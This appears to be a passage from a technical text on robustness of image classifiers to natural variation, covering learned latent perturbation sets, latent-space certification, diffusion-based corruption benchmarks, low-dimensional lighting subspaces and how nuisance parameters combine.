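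They prove that a well-trained model has both. For the first property, if the squared rebuilding error averages e over the encoder's distribution, then any ball that holds a share 1 − α of the probability contains a code with an error of at most e/(1 − α). Otherwise the codes in the ball alone would raise the average above e. The KL term limits how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, so this code also lies within a bounded distance of μ(x). The bound for the second property is looser by a factor that grows exponentially with the KL term. Wong and Kolter consider some gap desirable, because a set that contains many alterations should also contain pictures unlike x̃.

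The theorem about the first property applies only to large balls. The CIFAR-10 model's code has about 500 numbers, and a ball that holds half the probability of a 500-dimensional standard normal distribution has a radius of about 22. The theorem gives no useful bound for a radius of 3.9.

#### Worst-case accuracy at latent radius 3.9

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter used twelve corruptions at the highest severity, including blur, snow, frost, fog, contrast changes and heavy compression. They encoded held-out pairs and set ε to the largest ‖u‖, which was 28. The median was 3.9 and the upper quartile 10.2. They then attacked classifiers with 50 gradient steps on u.

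| Accuracy (%) | Unchanged | Corrupted | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 95.2 | 67.0 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random members of S(x) | 94.5 | 90.5 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst members found | 94.6 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

Training on the worst members raised accuracy at radius 3.9 from 17.8 to 66.1 per cent. (The paper's main text gives 17.8 for training on corrupted images, but its table has 37.2.) Most of the gain came from using the learned set, since training on random members already gave 63.3 per cent. Searching for the worst members mattered more at radius 10.2, where it added 12 points.

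The row for L∞ training is surprising because a similar network got only 6.0 per cent right in the worst case on turned and shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 50.7 per cent here. A plausible reason is that a decoder with 500 inputs can make many small changes of texture, much like pixel noise. The learned set is certainly not low-dimensional in the way a set with three parameters is. Its 500 numbers are about a sixth of the 3,072 pixel values and many times the 35 or so dimensions estimated for all of CIFAR-10. Its effective dimension may be much lower, though, because the KL term averages only 69, or about 0.14 per number, so most of the 500 numbers can't carry much information.

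All the attack figures come from a gradient search, so they are upper bounds. This kind of search may miss fewer failures with 500 parameters than it did with three, but Wong and Kolter had no exhaustive search to compare it with.

### What a learned set leaves out

A classifier could be right on every picture in S(x) and still fail on a real photograph outside it. At radius 3.9, S(x) omits half of the corrupted pictures, whose codes lie farther out. Which pictures it omits depends on the corruption, because Wong and Kolter found that each corruption occupies its own range of distances. Even a radius of 5 leaves out snow, frost, fog, glass blur and elastic distortion, while it includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and compression. The figure of 66.1 per cent therefore mainly reflects blur and compression, and is almost no evidence about snow.

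The ball of full radius 28 contains the codes of the corrupted pictures, but the decoder doesn't reproduce the pictures exactly. The mean squared error of the closest picture found was about 0.005 per pixel value. Over 3,072 values, this is an L2 distance of nearly 4 if the values run from 0 to 1, or about 1 if Wong and Kolter first divided them by their standard deviation, as is common. Either distance is larger than the radius of 0.5 in the usual L2 benchmark. Extending a result from S(x) to the real pictures would require showing that the classifier is also right in a ball of that size around every member of S(x), which is harder than the norm-ball problem.

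A learned set can also include unrealistic images, even when its average error is low. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a triangular spike of height a and width 2/a². With a = 1,000, its average under a standard normal distribution is below 0.001, but its maximum is 1,000. Training controls averages, so the decoder could still produce absurd images in a small part of the ball, and a worst-case search would move toward that part. A failure there doesn't show that the classifier would fail on any real picture. Wong and Kolter still prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, because a small set understates what an attacker can do.

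Training on the worst members did improve accuracy on some variation outside the training pairs. On three corruptions kept out of training (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturated colour), accuracy was 89.9 per cent, compared with 68.1 per cent for ordinary training. This is a fairly mild test because Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur.

### Certificates in the latent space

A learned map has one advantage over a formula in proofs. Because its decoder is a network with known weights, a verifier can treat the decoder and the classifier as one longer network with δ as its input. A chapter of Robey's thesis verifies classifiers against learned generators in this way. The method encloses the S-shaped functions in these networks between straight pieces and refines the pieces when the bounds are too loose. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous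 Vehicles* (2025) applies formal verification to a driving controller over convex regions of a latent space, with separate latent spaces for images with altered brightness and those with motion blur.

Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing instead, adding normal noise with standard deviation σ to u. The certified radius is again σ Φ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability of the right label. They took 10,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. If all 10,000 get the right label, p is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ.

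| Noise σ | Unchanged (%) | Certified, radius 2.7 (%) | Certified, radius 3.9 (%) | Certified, radius 10.2 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 93.8 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.22 | 94.0 | 66.1 | 15.3 | 0 |
| 3.19 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 39.4 | 0 |

Wong and Kolter chose each σ so that 3.2σ equals one of the three radii. A certificate at radius 10.2 therefore requires all 10,000 labels to be correct at σ = 3.19, and no image met this requirement. They suggest that such strong noise moves the codes towards the edge of the learned set, where few real corruptions lie. The 86.7 per cent reported at radius 2.7 equals the accuracy on unchanged images, which would mean that every correctly labelled image received a certificate. That seems unlikely given the drop to 39.4 per cent at radius 3.9, so the figure may be an error.

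*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) applies the same kind of smoothing to the latent space of an image generator. It also certifies predictions against changes in concepts, the human-readable attributes that some classifiers compute before predicting a label. For concepts, the noise flips each one with a fixed probability, and the certificate gives the number of flips the prediction can withstand.

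As with a formula, each proof covers only the pictures that the map produces, so even a correct proof may not cover snow as it appears on an actual road.

### Diffusion models with a slider

Newer generators make much more realistic pictures. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used Stable Diffusion, which makes an image by removing noise step by step under the guidance of a text description. For each class and each kind of change they trained a small correction to the model's weights and multiplied it by a number s:

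weights = original weights + s × correction

At s = 0 the model draws, say, an ordinary bus, and as s grows the same bus stands in deeper snow. The correction was applied only in the last 75 per cent of the steps, because the early steps set the layout of the picture. With the initial noise fixed, the pictures form a curve with a single parameter, s. But the starting picture is itself generated, so the method doesn't directly supply B(x) for a given photograph.

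The benchmark has 14 kinds of change, six of weather and eight of style, and 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and recorded each picture's failure point, the smallest severity s at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures in snow accumulated gradually, while many cartoon-style pictures failed at around s = 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a class for comic books. The ranking of classifiers changed with s, which a test at one severity would not have shown. For painted pictures, a standard vision transformer ranked above the others at low s and below them at high s.

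Strong corrections can destroy the object. Dünkel and colleagues therefore filtered the images with two other networks, which compared each image with a text description and with its unaltered version. The filter removed 88 per cent of the images that had lost their class and 12 per cent of the good ones. According to a user study, about 1 per cent of the remaining images don't show the class. These hardly affect an average over all images, but a search for the worst image would tend to pick them, so worst-case training with such a generator would need a stricter filter.

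Dünkel and colleagues also compared generated weather with real weather. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object kept an accuracy of about 95 per cent on generated rain, snow and fog up to s = 1.5, and its accuracy declined from s = 2. Even at the highest setting, it did better than on real photographs taken in such weather. They attribute this to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size. The gap could also arise if the generated weather is milder or more uniform than real weather, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

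### One severity setting and thousands of random values

A slider marked "snow" has one parameter, but describing a snowfall can take hundreds. If 200 flakes are visible and each has a size, a brightness and two position coordinates, the total is 800. A program that simulates snow draws most of these numbers at random, so they don't appear in its settings. Fixing the random draw and varying the severity gives a curve of images. Letting both vary gives a much larger set, and a learned map with eight parameters can reach only a thin slice of it.

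Sensor noise is the extreme case. Suppose each of the 3,072 values of a small photograph gets an independent normal error with standard deviation s = 0.1. The only setting is s, but the noisy pictures spread in all 3,072 directions. About 95 per cent of them lie between 5.4 and 5.7 from the original in L2. A flat eight-dimensional slice through the original would capture on average 8/3072, or 0.26 per cent, of the squared length of the noise. A new noisy picture would still be about 5.5 from the closest point on the slice, so the slice approximates it hardly better than the original photograph does. A 500-dimensional slice would reduce that distance only to about 5.1.

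On MNIST, Wong and Kolter found the same difference between structured changes and noise. They trained one model on rotated, scaled and moved digits and others on digits with L∞ noise of radius 0.3. For the geometric changes, the closest member of the learned set had an error of 0.11 and a random member 0.54. For the noise, the closest member had an error of 0.25 to 0.27 and a random one 0.32, so searching the whole set was almost no better than picking a member at random. The KL term was 22 for the geometric changes and about 600 for the noise, though they gave it a much lower weight for the noise. Noise can't be summarised in a short code because the noise in one pixel doesn't help to predict the noise in another. For CIFAR-10, they left out the three noise corruptions in the standard collection because these resemble norm-bounded perturbations.

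#### Worst case or average

Withstanding all such noise is harder for a classifier than withstanding nearly all of it. As in the norm ball, the worst noise changes a linear score about 55 times as much as typical noise of the same length, so a classifier can be right on almost every noisy picture and wrong on a few. Requiring it to be right on all of them amounts to requiring robustness in an L2 ball of radius 5.5, eleven times the radius in the usual benchmark.

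Nobody arranges snowflakes to fool a classifier, so for weather the stricter demand is usually unnecessary. A sensible compromise separates the few parameters that matter from the random field n:

min over w of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of E_n[ ℓ(G(x, δ, n), y; w) ] ]

For falling snow, δ might be the snow's density and the wind direction, and n the positions of the flakes. Estimating the inner average takes only random draws of n, however many numbers n contains, and the search over δ remains low-dimensional. This does not protect against someone who can control n, for example by sticking white dots on a road sign.

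The slice learned by Robey and colleagues may work for a similar reason. Their map produces only some of the possible snowfalls, but training on its outputs raised accuracy on ImageNet-C snow by 10 points, even though those images have different flakes in different places. If having too many parameters were the main obstacle, we would expect larger gains for changes with few parameters. Accuracy did rise more for brightness, by 26 points, but it rose by only 9 for contrast.

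### Lighting has endless parameters and few dimensions

A set of images with many parameters needn't be thick, and lighting is an example. Light can reach an object from every direction with a different strength, so describing the lighting fully takes a function on a sphere, which means infinitely many numbers. Yet the possible images of the object from a fixed viewpoint form a very simple set.

A matte (Lambertian) surface looks equally bright from all viewing directions. A distant lamp in direction l gives a patch with normal direction n a brightness proportional to max(0, n·l) times the fraction of light the patch reflects. Light from several lamps adds up, so the average of two images taken under different lighting is the image the camera would record with both sets of lamps on at half strength. The set of images under all possible lighting is therefore convex, unlike the set of shifted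 images. For a convex object, the exact dimension of this set is the number of different surface normals, which can be in the thousands.

Almost all of these dimensions are negligible. Basri and Jacobs, in *Lambertian Reflectance and Linear Subspaces*, prove that the images of a convex matte object under distant lighting lie close to a nine-dimensional linear subspace. They write the lighting as a sum of spherical harmonics, the counterpart on a sphere of sine waves on a line. There are 2j + 1 harmonics of degree j, and higher degrees describe finer detail. Each patch collects light from a whole hemisphere, which blurs the lighting, so reflection multiplies every harmonic of degree j by the same factor. For degrees 0 to 4 the factors are

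π, 2π/3, π/4, 0, −π/24

When a single distant lamp lights a surface, spherical harmonics of degree 0 account for 37.5 per cent of the squared brightness over all possible normals, those of degree 1 for 50 per cent and those of degree 2 for 11.7 per cent. Together, these 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 harmonics account for 99.2 per cent. Multiplying each harmonic by the reflectance of the surface gives nine basis images for the object, and any image of it under distant light is close to a weighted sum of these nine. With coloured lamps, each colour channel has its own nine weights, which makes 27 weights in total.

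The approximation is excellent for recognising faces or estimating the lighting, but it is too coarse to replace the exact set in a proof about a fragile network. The missing 0.8 per cent of squared brightness is about 9 per cent of the image's L2 length. For an image with L2 length 20, this is 1.8, slightly more than the distance from the centre of the usual L∞ ball to its corner.

Real objects also cast shadows on themselves and have shiny spots. *Nine Points of Light* reports that images with cast shadows still lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, though one with somewhat more dimensions. Lighting in whole rooms is harder to model. Wong and Kolter learned a lighting map from about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The map uses a code of 256 numbers to produce images of 70,125 values. They used it to train networks that label the material at each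 pixel. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2 per cent accuracy under real lighting and 27.1 per cent under the worst lighting found in the learned set. Training on the worst lighting found in that set gave 41.7 and 35.4 per cent, so it raised worst-case accuracy over the learned set but lowered accuracy under real lighting.

### How parameters add up

Several nuisances usually vary at once. If one has m₁ parameters, another has m₂, and they vary independently, the combined reachable set has up to m₁ + m₂ dimensions. An object's position and orientation take six parameters, and matte lighting in greyscale adds about nine, for a total of about 15. The combined set has fewer dimensions only if the changes overlap, as when a brighter lamp and a longer exposure have the same effect on the picture.

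The size of a grid is the product of the sizes for each nuisance, and the number of balls needed to cover the set multiplies in roughly the same way. The table assumes ten values per parameter and a computer that classifies 1,000 images per second. The last column gives the limit on training data from the VC dimension argument, in multiples of v.

| Nuisances | m | Grid settings | Time per photograph | Data limit |
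| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn and two shifts | 3 | 10³ | 1 second | 15 |
| The same with brightness, contrast and blur | 6 | 10⁶ | 17 minutes | 26 |
| One learned code | 8 | 10⁸ | 28 hours | 33 |
| Pose and matte lighting | 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 years | 57 |
| Two learned codes | 16 | 10¹⁶ | 317,000 years | 61 |

Exhaustive search over the variations of a single photograph is feasible with up to about six parameters, but not with fifteen. The amount of data needed grows far more slowly with the number of parameters, so learning to withstand many nuisances may not require many more photographs.

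The parameter count m can also overstate the difficulty. Nine of the fifteen parameters in the fourth row are weights in a sum of basis images. Every pixel value is an exact linear function of these weights, so linear bounds enclose that part of the set without including any images outside it. A verifier may still have to split the range of weights because its bounds become looser inside the network, but it doesn't need a fine grid to describe the images. The six pose parameters do require small cells, because pixel values depend on them nonlinearly.

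Robey and colleagues avoided the growth in m when they combined learned maps. They trained one map for each change and applied them in turn, but gave both the same δ:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

The combined set therefore has at most as many dimensions as δ has numbers, instead of twice as many. Each amount of fog comes with whatever contrast the same code produces, and most other combinations are missing. Classifiers trained on these sets still did better than ordinary ones on pictures with both changes. Accuracy rose from 13.6 to 49.9 per cent on house numbers with higher brightness and lower contrast, from 8.4 to 23.2 on ImageNet photographs with lower contrast and fog, and from 53.3 to 58.3 with higher brightness and snow. These are real gains in average accuracy, because the training data contained no picture with both changes. Testing the worst combination would require a separate δ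 for each map. With two eight-number codes, that means searching the sixteen dimensions in the last row of the table.
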